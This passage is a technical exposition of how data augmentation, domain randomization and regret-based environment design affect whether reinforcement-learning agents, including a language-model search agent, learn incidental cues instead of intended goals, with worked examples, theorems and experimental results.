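PPO, the algorithm from the Sonic experiments, learns in a different way. It directly raises or lowers the probability of each recorded action, and it reuses each batch for several updates. After the first of these updates, the policy is no longer the one that chose the actions. PPO corrects for this by weighting each record with a ratio:

objective = average of [ π(a | o) / π_old(a | o) ] · A(o, a)

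Here π_old(a | o) is the probability the policy gave action a when it collected the data, π(a | o) is the probability it gives that action now, and A is the advantage. Before the first update, the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1.

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show that altering the pictures breaks this correction. The agent chose its action from the clean picture, but the program now computes the action's probability from the altered one:

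π(a | f(o)) / π_old(a | o)

An agent in front of a pit might jump with probability 0.8 and run on with probability 0.2. When the program recolours the picture, the same network might give 0.4 and 0.6. No learning has taken place yet, so the ratio of the new probability to the old should be 1 for both actions, but it is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for jumping and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for running on.

Let the advantage be +1 for jumping and −4 for running on. The correct objective is then

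0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · (−4) = 0

With the wrong ratios it becomes

0.8 · 0.5 · 1 + 0.2 · 3 · (−4) = −2

The value −2 would be right for an agent that acts on recoloured pictures, but this agent acts on clean ones. More data doesn't remove the error, so it is a bias rather than noise. The error disappears only if the policy gives the same probabilities for both pictures, which is what augmentation is supposed to teach.

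PPO also uses the ratio to limit how far the policy moves in one round of updates. In the experiments of Raileanu and colleagues, once the ratio for a successful action passes 1.2, PPO stops raising that action's probability. Suppose running on had turned out well. Its ratio on the recoloured picture starts at 3, so PPO learns nothing from that success, even though the policy hasn't moved.

Dividing by π_old(a | f(o)) instead would make the ratio start at 1, but this is also incorrect, because the old policy never chose an action from the altered image. The problem affects algorithms that weight recorded actions by such a ratio, but not SADA's actor loss, because there the actor picks a new action at every update.

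Raileanu and colleagues also found that, in three video games, PPO with naive grayscale and random convolution did much worse than PPO without augmentation. But when they chose the best transformation for each of 16 games, naive augmentation beat plain PPO on average. This suggests that the benefit of a well-chosen transformation can outweigh the bias.

### DrAC: penalizing a difference in outputs

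The solution of Raileanu and colleagues, data-regularized actor-critic or DrAC, leaves PPO's objective on clean pictures and uses altered ones only in two penalties:

J = J_PPO − λ ( G_π + G_V )

G_π = KL[ π(· | o) ‖ π(· | f(o)) ]

G_V = ( V(o) − V(f(o)) )²

J_PPO is PPO's usual objective, and λ sets the strength of the penalties (0.1 in their experiments). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are the same. For the agent at the pit, it is

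0.8 · ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.33

The penalties treat the network's outputs on the clean picture as fixed targets and adjust the network only through its outputs on the altered picture. If the agent recognizes the pit by its colour, it has to reach the same answer without that colour, which favours features such as the pit's shape. The penalties don't discourage the agent from using a cue that the transformation leaves intact, because that cue is available in both pictures.

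The best transformation varies from game to game in ways that are hard to guess. Ninja and Jumper look alike, yet colour jitter worked best in Ninja and random convolution in Jumper. Raileanu and colleagues therefore also let the program choose during training. Before each update, it picks the transformation f with the highest score:

score(f) = average recent return with f + c · √( log t / N(f) )

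Here t is the number of updates so far, N(f) is the number of times the program has picked f, and c sets how much the program explores. The second term makes the program more likely to retry transformations it has rarely used.

These returns come from the training levels, where following an incidental cue earns full reward. A transformation that hides the cue may lower the return for a while. Automatic selection is therefore a reasonable way to find a transformation that helps learning, but it is not especially likely to find one that breaks a spurious correlation.

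A penalty can also apply to the network's internal features. Wang and colleagues require the features from an altered picture to match those from the clean one. They note that features can match even if they are irrelevant to the task, such as those representing the agent's shadow. To filter these out, they also require the current features and the action to predict the next frame's features. That may remove some irrelevant details, but a shadow moves with the agent and is about as predictable as the agent itself.

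### The assumption of invariance

All of these algorithms assume that the transformation doesn't change the right answer. Kostrikov and colleagues write the assumption as

Q(o, a) = Q( f(o, ν), a )

for every observation o, every action a and every setting ν of the transformation. For DrAC, Raileanu and colleagues state it as two conditions: the policy and the value of the observation must both stay the same.

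The assumption holds when only the background theme of a game changes. A pit stays in the same place, and jumping over it is worth just as much. Raileanu and colleagues tested their agents on this case by replacing the background of a frame with one from another game and measuring how much the policy's action probabilities changed, on a scale where zero means no change. The average was 0.25 for PPO and 0.16 for DrAC with automatic choice of transformation, so DrAC reduced the agents' dependence on the background but did not eliminate it.

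The assumption fails when the program mirrors a picture in a game where the agent moves left and right. The mirrored picture shows the coin on the left, but the recorded action still moves the agent right, the same mismatch as with the cheese painted into a recorded frame. Swapping left and right in the action would fix this, but these algorithms alter only the picture.

Whether a transformation is safe can also depend on what the actions mean. Lerman and Bi point out that rotating the picture may not preserve the reward if the agent earns it by moving right. But if the actions are forces at a robot's joints, rotating the picture is like tilting the camera, and the same forces are still correct as long as the agent can tell which way is up. Almuzairee and colleagues trained simulated walking robots with rotations of up to 180 degrees.

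A transformation can also break the assumption by erasing information the agent needs, as grayscale would in a game where red and green keys open different doors. None of the five algorithms checks for this. With RAD, the agent trains on records in which a grey key sometimes opens the door and sometimes doesn't. DrAC penalizes the agent for responding differently to the coloured key and its grey copy, even though it should respond to the colour.

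## Theory: when variation removes a cue

Whether varying a feature helps depends on how the feature relates to the task-relevant state, meaning everything that determines the right action, such as the positions of the mouse, the walls and the cheese. Recolouring the keys does harm because the right action depends on their colour, while recolouring a wall is harmless but doesn't always help.

### Independence matters more than range

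Write s for the task-relevant state, e for the cue and a* for the right action. A designer can safely vary e if

P(a* | s, e) = P(a* | s)

Once the task-relevant state s is known, the cue adds no information about the right action. The colour of a key fails this condition if s leaves it out. The colour of the goal also fails it when the task is to reach a red goal, an example from *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020).

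The clock in Sonic meets the condition, because a player who sees the pit knows when to jump without looking at the time. But an agent that hasn't learned to recognize pits can use the time instead. To make the clock useless as a substitute, the designer must also break its link with the state:

P(e | s) = P(e)

When both conditions hold, the cue doesn't help to predict the right action, whichever parts of the state the agent has learned to recognize.

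Medical researchers use the same idea when they assign a treatment at random, so that the patients who receive it are not healthier to begin with. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) compares domain randomization to a randomized controlled trial. A simulator that picks the wall colour at random, regardless of where the goal is, breaks any link between colour and goal location.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) builds this independence into the training data. The method gives one scene two independently drawn appearances, e and e′. The network receives the picture with appearance e, but its prediction target comes from the version with e′. Appearance e therefore can't help the network predict the target.

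Varying a feature widely doesn't guarantee that it is independent of the goal. Suppose a simulated table holds five objects, and each gets a new random colour in every episode, but the goal is always the brightest of the five, perhaps because the simulator points a lamp at it. Over thousands of episodes the goal appears in nearly every hue, so its colours look well randomized, but an agent can still succeed every time by reaching for the brightest object.

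A weaker link can still be useful to the agent. Let the brightness of the other four objects be uniform between 0 and 1, and that of the goal uniform between 0.5 and 1. The brightest object is then the goal with probability

2 ∫ x⁴ dx, from x = 0.5 to x = 1, ≈ 0.39

compared with 0.20 for a random choice. More hues would not change this number. Drawing the brightness of all five objects from the same distribution would bring it down to 0.20, and Tobin and colleagues did the equivalent for textures when they trained their object detector.

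Mozifian and colleagues treat both randomization and augmentation as interventions, the term in causal inference for setting a variable from outside instead of letting it take its usual value. One of their two results applies when the reward depends linearly on the state variables, with normally distributed noise. If training includes an intervention on every state variable, the data are enough to identify which ones directly cause the reward. The values needn't be realistic, as long as they vary along the dimensions that vary in the real world. This fits the success of Tobin's random checkerboards.

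According to Mozifian and colleagues' other result, an intervention is valid, meaning it improves generalization, if it leaves the rewards and the course of events unchanged. The table with the brightest goal is a counterexample to a strong reading of this result. The lamp changes only the picture, so varying it meets this condition, but the agent can still rely on brightness. The condition is a good test of whether variation damages the task, but meeting it doesn't show that the variation removes a cue.

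### A cue that fails in one level out of a hundred

Reward can correct a cue-following agent even if some correlation remains, provided that the cue fails often enough. Let α be the share of training levels in which the cue and the goal are in different places. A mouse that follows the cue earns 1 when they coincide and 0 otherwise, so its average return is

(1 − α) · 1 + α · 0 = 1 − α

The best possible average return is 1, so a policy that follows the cue falls short by only α. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so suppose it ends with a policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best.

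| α | Average return of the cue-follower | Within 0.02 of the best? | Chance of no distinguishing level among 64 | Chance among 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | yes | 94% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | yes | 53% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | no | 0.1% | almost none |

The chance that n randomly drawn levels include no distinguishing level is (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.01 and 64 levels per batch, about half the updates contain no evidence against the cue. Most of the others contain one level where the corner is empty and 63 where running to the corner worked. Larger batches include a distinguishing level more often, but they don't change the cue-follower's average return, which is still acceptable.

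Raising α to 0.1 rules out a mouse that always runs to the corner, but not every mouse with a bad habit. If a mouse fails in a fraction f of the distinguishing levels, its average loss is αf. Training can therefore accept any policy with

f ≤ 0.02 / α

At α = 0.1, this allows the mouse to fail in a fifth of the distinguishing levels, for example by missing the cheese whenever it is near the right-hand wall. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the mouse's average return could fall to 0.8.

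Now suppose the simulator places the cheese uniformly at random on one of 169 open squares. The cheese is in the corner in one level out of 169 on average, so α is about 0.994 and f can be at most about 2%. Making the cheese's position independent of the corner therefore limits the habit far more than adding occasional exceptions does.

### Average return and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this reasoning into two theorems. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the real task, and non-distinguishing otherwise. The share of C-distinguishing levels is α in training and a larger β in deployment. The average return of policy π on the real task is V(π; train) in training and V(π; deploy) in deployment, and ε is the tolerance of training, which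 was 0.02 above.

**Theorem 1.** If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that training can accept, because

V(π; train) ≥ max V(·; train) − ε

but that is optimal for the proxy in deployment, with

V(π; deploy) < max V(·; deploy) − βC

The proof constructs a policy π that does what is best for the proxy in every level. In distinguishing levels, π chooses among the options that are best for the proxy and takes one that loses more than C on the real task. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average training loss is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. If α = 0.01, β = 1, C = 0.9 and the best policy's return in deployment is 1, a policy that looks almost perfect in training loses more than 90% of the attainable return in deployment.

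The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave out inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others. If recognizing cheese is easier for the network than recognizing a corner, training may find the right policy even when α is tiny.

The second theorem replaces average return with regret, a policy's shortfall from the best return possible in the same level:

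G(π; θ) = max V(·; θ) − V(π; θ)

where θ is the level. Minimax regret training seeks the policy whose largest regret, over all mixes of levels, is as small as possible.

**Theorem 2.** If the largest regret of π is within ε of the lowest achievable, then for every mix of levels in deployment

V(π; deploy) ≥ max V(·; deploy) − ε

The proof relies on the agent seeing the whole level. One policy could then, in principle, act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mix of levels.

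The share α does not appear in this result. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has a regret of 1 in that maze, whether such mazes make up a tenth of the training levels or a millionth. Averaging shrinks the penalty in proportion to how rare the maze is, but taking the maximum does not. Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best return on every possible mix of levels is an approximate minimax regret policy. Training on average return can still produce such a policy, but does not guarantee it.

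Regret-based unsupervised environment design puts this objective into practice. An automatic procedure called the adversary picks or builds levels where the agent's estimated regret is high, and the agent trains on them. If the levels it chooses come within η of the worst-case regret, the guarantee weakens only from ε to ε + η.

An adversary that looks for levels with a low return can keep choosing mazes in which walls surround the cheese. Every policy has a return of zero in such a maze, so the agent learns nothing. In one grid-world test by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, about 80% of the levels that such adversaries kept in most training runs were unsolvable. Maximizing regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an unsolvable maze is also zero, so the regret is zero.

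### What the regret guarantee assumes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that distinguishing levels are available for training and that the reward is right in those levels, but not that anyone knows the proxy in advance. If the program that computes the reward checks whether the mouse is in the corner instead of whether it has reached the cheese, it will reward the wrong behaviour in the levels that should correct it, and adding more such levels would strengthen that behaviour.

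The adversary must also be able to measure regret, which requires the best possible return in each level. Usually nobody knows this number. One estimate that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use is

estimated regret = highest return so far in this level − average return of the current policy

If the mouse has always run to the corner, it has never reached cheese at the bottom right, so both terms are zero. The estimate is therefore zero although the true regret is 1, and the adversary has no incentive to keep the level. The mouse has to reach the cheese by chance at least once before the estimate can rise.

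According to Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and the problem is worse in larger environments. They propose an estimate based on negative advantages, such as when a mouse finds the corner empty. This estimate may therefore work better for incidental cues, although they did not test that example.

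The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose a mouse can open only one of two closed doors, and there is cheese behind one of them. The two versions of this level look identical. Opening a door at random gives an expected regret of 0.5 in both, and no policy has a lower worst case. If the set of levels includes this pair, a policy can also have a regret of 0.5 in every ordinary maze and still satisfy the minimax objective exactly, because improving in the mazes would not lower its largest regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined objective, developed by Michael Beukman and others in 2024, could address this. It keeps reducing regret in the other levels once the worst case can't improve.

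### When the agent has to identify its environment

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses the case where an agent can't directly see some property of its environment, such as friction. It describes each possible environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the states, the actions, the reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The simulator is a set U of MDPs that differ only in those probabilities.

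Randomization draws one member of U for each episode of H steps, all with equal probability, without telling the agent which. This arrangement is a latent MDP. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the exact optimum:

π_DR = the policy with the highest average return over U

They then ask how much this policy loses in the real environment M*, compared with a policy designed for M* alone:

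gap = V*(M*) − V(π_DR; M*)

The largest possible gap is H, which corresponds to losing everything at every step. They also assume that M* is itself a member of U, and that from any state the agent can reach any other in an expected D steps or fewer if it takes the best route. Their upper bounds, leaving out constant factors, are:

| Set of simulated environments | Further condition | The gap is at most of order |
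| --- | --- | --- |
| M environments | any two differ clearly (by at least δ) in the effect of some action | D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| M environments | none | D √( M³ H log(MH) ) |
| infinitely many | return changes smoothly near M* | D √( d H log(HN) ) / p + Lρ |

S is the number of states. In the last row, d and N measure how complex the set is, p is the probability of drawing an environment within distance ρ of the real one, and L limits how fast the policy's return changes with that distance.

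The bounds are most informative for long episodes. Ignoring the logarithm, the second grows with the square root of H. Making an episode 100 times longer therefore raises the bound on the total loss about 10 times and cuts the bound on the loss per step to about a tenth. When the environments differ clearly, the total grows only with powers of log H, because the agent can soon work out which one it is in and then act optimally. Without that condition, no method can do much better than square-root growth for long episodes. Chen and colleagues show that for any policy there is a set of M environments in which its gap is at least of order √(DMH).

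These results require a policy with memory. The best policy for a single known MDP needs only the current state, but a policy for an unknown one also needs to use what has happened so far. The proof for clearly different environments constructs a policy that tries the actions whose effects differ most between the candidate environments, rules out candidates that don't fit what it observes, and then follows the best policy for the one that remains. A policy without memory can't do this, and in the worst case its loss grows in proportion to H.

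### Why rare environments weaken the bound

The proof then connects this constructed policy to π_DR, whose behaviour is unknown. Suppose the constructed policy has a gap of at most B in every environment. Since π_DR has the highest average return, its average gap is also at most B, so its gaps in the M environments sum to at most MB. None of them can be negative, so the gap in the real environment is at most MB.

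The arithmetic is the same as in the mouse example, where an average loss of 0.02 allowed a loss of 0.02/α in the levels that made up a share α of training. Here, the real environment makes up a share 1/M, so we divide B by 1/M to get MB. For an infinite set, p replaces 1/M.

The probability p can become tiny when a designer varies many settings. If ten settings vary independently and each has a 10% chance of landing near its real value, all ten do so about once in ten billion draws. The bound is then far larger than H and therefore uninformative. Yet Peng and colleagues' policy, trained with 95 varied settings, still worked well on the real arm. The bound is probably too pessimistic here because many settings hardly affect the task, and environments that differ only in those settings can count as close.

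Chen and colleagues also give an example in which the loss is large. A version simplified to 100 steps has 405 environments and two actions. The safe action has an expected reward of 0.5 per step in every environment. The risky action has an expected reward of 1 in one environment and below 0.25 in the other 404. Trying the risky action once loses more than 0.25 in each of those 404, or more than 101 in total, and can gain at most 50 in the exceptional environment. The policy with the best average return therefore never tries the risky action. If the exceptional environment is the real one, the agent earns 50 instead of 100.

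Unlike in Theorem 1, training here is perfect. If a mouse can see the cheese, even one distinguishing level in a million gives a perfect optimizer a reason to go to the cheese, because looking doesn't reduce its reward. In Chen's example, the agent must give up reward to find out which environment it is in, and on average the gain from the rare environment doesn't make up for that loss.

The assumption that the agent can always get from any state to any other rules out mistakes with permanent consequences. To show why it is needed, Chen and colleagues describe environments in which the agent makes one choice at the start. One option leads to a state that gives a reward forever, and the others lead to states that give none. The right option differs between environments, and the agent can't know it beforehand. It can only guess, so with M options it misses almost all the available reward with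 probability 1 − 1/M.

The bounds can therefore hold even if the agent keeps using an incidental cue. A mouse that checks the corner, finds nothing and then searches the rest of the maze loses only the time spent on the detour. If the corner had a trapdoor, the mouse would lose the whole episode by making the same first guess. The analysis also applies more closely to randomized dynamics, such as friction, than to randomized appearance, such as wallpaper, because the environments differ in how they respond to actions and the agent observes the state directly rather than through an image.

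*Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists results on how much data randomization needs in linear systems, and a proof that offline domain randomization is statistically consistent. Offline domain randomization uses existing data to choose the distribution of settings. Consistency means, roughly, that the estimate approaches the right answer as the data grows. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same latent-MDP model as Chen and colleagues, and also assumes that the simulator can produce the real environment.

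### Features outside the simulator's settings

None of these guarantees covers a feature that the simulator can't vary. Suppose the cheese is yellow in every level because nobody gave it a colour setting. Seeking yellow and seeking cheese then earn the same return in every level the simulator can build. A mouse that seeks yellow has zero regret in all of them, so it is a minimax regret policy, and even an ideal adversary would find nothing to correct. In a kitchen with white cheese and a yellow napkin, the mouse would go to the napkin. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which covers any mix of the simulator's levels but no level outside them.

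Chen's bounds fail for a similar reason, since they assume that the real environment is in U and the kitchen is not. A nearly correct simulator may not be enough either. The bound for infinite sets requires the return to change gradually near the real environment, but changing the cheese from yellow to white can reduce the mouse's return from 1 to 0 while altering only a few pixels. Mozifian and colleagues' result on identifying the causes of reward has the same limit, because it requires an intervention on every variable and colour would be left out.

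For cases where no distinguishing level is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to 2024 work by Tu Trinh and others, in which the agent detects that a situation is unfamiliar and asks an expert what to do. Such an agent can be trained without white cheese in the simulator, but it must notice that the kitchen is unfamiliar before it reaches the napkin.

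## Experiments that plant a cue and then break it

Researchers can plant a cue to measure how much training variation is needed to stop an agent from relying on it. They build training levels in which some feature goes with the reward, choose how often the two are separated, and then test the agent in levels where following the feature fails. Because they know what the cue is, they can distinguish an agent that follows it from one that is lost.

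### A coin at the end of every level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always next to the end wall. Layouts and obstacles changed from level to level, and the only reward was 10 for touching the coin. In test levels with the coin at a random reachable place, the agents still dodged the obstacles, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end.

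An agent running to the end of a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it less often, even when the coin was at the end of every training level. Seeing the coin therefore probably influenced them somewhat.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a fixed share of the training levels. Randomizing just 2% of levels "greatly improved" the agents' pursuit of the coin, and larger shares helped more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described 2% as enough to prevent the failure, a slightly stronger claim than the original. Langosco and colleagues did not test shares between zero and 2%, so a smaller share might also have helped.

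A maze experiment in the same work was less encouraging. The cheese was at first always in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed it at random within a region around that corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Although the cheese was no longer exactly in the corner in most of these levels, heading for the upper right still worked, whereas in CoinRun the few displaced coins could be anywhere in the level. The goal's position in the levels that separate it from the cue therefore seems to matter, as well as the number of such levels.

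The critic in CoinRun had apparently learned to value the wall at the end of the level, while the actor had learned to move right. On 950 images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing the coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just to the left of the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there. Correcting the critic may therefore not be enough to correct the agent's behaviour.

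### Identical training, different preferences

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, the yellow colour was an incidental cue.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that this comparison was not quite fair. The program shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. They therefore built a simpler version with pure colours, a 5 by 5 maze and no dead ends. Each training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them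 in more than 10 million episodes.

The experiment began with 100 agents whose training differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order and content of its training levels. After 10 million steps of training, each agent attempted the same 1,000 new levels. A competent agent needed about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so the step count could be used to distinguish a change of goal from a loss of skill.

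Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, even though the designer had treated both groups the same way.

Their explanation starts with the network's input, which is an image stored as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the highest value in the red and green grids and zero in the blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. If it relies on the red grid, a green line doesn't show up, but the yellow gem does. If it relies on the green grid, both objects show up, and the line also has the familiar shape.

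A further experiment supports part of this account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on a black background and gave them a choice between a red and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in choosing between a red line and a yellow gem (R² = 0.56). The rest must come from something other than this preference for a grid.

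They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Just one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single pure colour. A researcher who trained five such agents would have about a 1% chance of including any particular one of the 512.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not vary the goal's colour during training, so their experiments don't show how much variation would have fixed the problem. They also caution that the maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything general about shape. Even so, their results give good reason to distrust conclusions about an agent's goal based on a single training run.

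### How rare distinguishing levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect of varying α, the share of distinguishing levels, over a much wider range than the CoinRun experiment did. They built three grid worlds, each with a maze of 13 by 13 squares. The agent receives a stack of grids rather than a coloured picture, and the grids mark the positions of the walls, the mouse and the objects.

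- In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary levels have the cheese in the top left corner. Distinguishing levels have it anywhere in the maze.
- In Cheese on a Dish, ordinary levels have the cheese lying on a dish at a random position. Distinguishing levels have the two in separate places, and reaching either one ends the episode. Six grids mark the dish and only one marks the cheese, which makes the dish easier for the network to pick up.
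- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key early is nearly the best approach. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so most of the keys are useless and collecting them wastes time.

α ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 included for comparison. The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. Each agent was then tested on 256 levels from the generator of distinguishing levels.

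With plain randomization, which draws every training level from a fixed mix, the agents followed the cue unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels, they competently went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so a lack of skill doesn't explain their low rewards.

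The agents that failed at low α had seen plenty of distinguishing levels. Each round of training used 256 levels for 128 steps each, so 200 million steps amount to roughly 6,100 rounds and 1.6 million levels. At an α of 1%, about 16,000 of those were distinguishing levels, yet mice in Cheese in the Corner still tended to run to the corner. This result is consistent with the theorem on average return in the previous section.

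Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, agents trained by plain randomization gradually stopped following the dish after the first 200 million steps. At lower values of α, further training brought smaller and smaller gains, even when Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended it to 1.5 billion steps.

The threshold also depended on how the network received the cue. When only one grid marked the dish, as for the cheese, plain randomization was fairly robust even at small values of α. Adding more grids for the dish made plain randomization much more vulnerable, even though the task, the reward and the share of distinguishing levels stayed the same.

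### Replaying and editing levels with high regret

If ordinary levels outnumber the distinguishing ones, a training program can compensate by using the distinguishing ones more often. It can find them without labels, because an agent that follows the cue usually has high regret on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods of unsupervised environment design that work this way. Both keep a store of 4,096 levels.

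Prioritized level replay, or PLR, works as follows in the version by Minqi Jiang and others (2021) that they used:

1. Draw a batch of new levels from the usual mix and run the agent in them, without training on the results.
2. Estimate the agent's regret in each level, and keep the levels with the highest estimates in the store.
3. In other rounds, draw a batch from the store, favouring levels with high estimates. Train the agent on these levels and update their estimates.

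On average, the program ran two rounds of scoring new levels for each round of training.

ACCEL, which Jack Parker-Holder and others introduced in 2022, does the same and adds a step after each training round:

4. Copy the levels that the agent has just trained on and make small random changes to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. Run the agent in the copies, estimate its regret, and store the copies with the highest estimates.

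Suppose one maze in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner. Under plain randomization, the agent trains on that maze in one round and probably never sees it again. With PLR, if the regret estimate detects that the mouse ran to the corner and missed the cheese, the maze is stored and replayed until the mouse solves it. ACCEL also makes copies with different walls, so one such maze can produce many distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, the edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL still had to find the first one in the usual mix of levels.

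Abdel Sadek and colleagues paired each method with two ways of calculating regret. The first is the estimate from the previous section, which subtracts the agent's current average return from its highest return so far in the level. The second subtracts the current average return from the best possible return, which a separate program calculates exactly by finding the shortest routes through the maze. Exact regret can be calculated in small grid worlds, but seldom in realistic tasks.

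In Cheese in the Corner, PLR and ACCEL were both robust when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whether they used estimated or exact regret. Plain randomization failed at that share. Some of the four combinations remained robust with fewer distinguishing levels. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust overall, while ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

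None of the four could find a distinguishing level when α was zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed ACCEL's edits to move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. This variant filled its store with distinguishing levels even though the original mix contained none, and the agents learned the intended goal. In another variant, the last edit redrew the level's type according to the original mix, so a copy of a distinguishing level usually became an ordinary one. This variant did worse than standard ACCEL, which suggests that copying distinguishing levels accounts for much of the benefit.

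Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave every method the same number of training steps, but PLR and ACCEL also ran extra episodes to score levels, which limits the comparison between methods. In a set of 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was, some of the resulting agents still failed when the cheese was in particular places.

ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain randomization in Keys and Chests. The likely reason is that the agent seldom opened many chests by chance in the distinguishing levels, where chests are scarce. Its highest return so far was then a poor guide to the best possible return. These invented numbers, which ignore the discount for later rewards, show the effect:

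| Level | Best possible return | Highest so far | Current average | Estimated regret | True regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinguishing (10 keys, 3 chests) | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary (3 keys, 10 chests) | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent has far more to learn from the distinguishing level, but the program keeps the ordinary one because its estimated regret is higher. ACCEL then fills the store with copies of the ordinary level. PLR has the same bias but doesn't compound it by copying levels, and plain randomization keeps the original share of distinguishing levels. ACCEL worked well with exact regret in the same world, so the problem was the estimate rather than the aim of reducing the largest regret.

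### Weakening a tag in a language model's prompts

Yang and colleagues trained language-model agents that learned to search the web when a prompt contained an irrelevant tag that had accompanied factual questions in training. In further runs, the cue was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. At first, only factual questions carried the instruction. Yang and colleagues then added it to some mathematics questions too, until it was equally common on both kinds and no longer helped predict when a search would be useful.

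The table shows how often the trained agents searched the web on mathematics problems, where searching is unnecessary. The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate collection of school mathematics problems.

| Share of training questions with the instruction that were factual | DeepMath, with / without the instruction | Difference (points) | GSM8K, with / without the instruction | Difference (points) |
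| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 23.4% / 1.7% | +21.7 | 9.5% / 0.0% | +9.5 |
| 90% | 13.4% / 1.3% | +12.1 | 9.7% / 0.7% | +9.0 |
| 80% | 13.5% / 1.8% | +11.7 | 8.7% / 0.3% | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.6% / 0.6% | 0.0 | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.5% / 0.1% | +1.4 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0 |
| 50% | 3.3% / 1.2% | +2.1 | 0.7% / 0.0% | +0.7 |

The effect disappears between 80% and 70%. The small differences in the last two rows are probably unimportant, because an agent whose training questions never included the instruction showed differences of 1.5 and 1.8 points.

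Each row comes from a single training run with one random seed and only 30 steps, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The GSM8K results aren't an independent replication of the DeepMath results, because both come from the same trained agent. Given what happened with the coloured lines, the exact position of the drop deserves little weight. The broader pattern is more credible, since all three runs with a strong correlation produced the habit and none of the three with a weaker one did. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold holds for other cues or for longer training.

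When Yang and colleagues attached tags that resembled computer code to the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points, compared with 39.2 for the tag that imitated a web index. Both kinds of tag accompanied every factual question in training, but the model had presumably already seen web labels alongside searches, which would make that link easier to learn.

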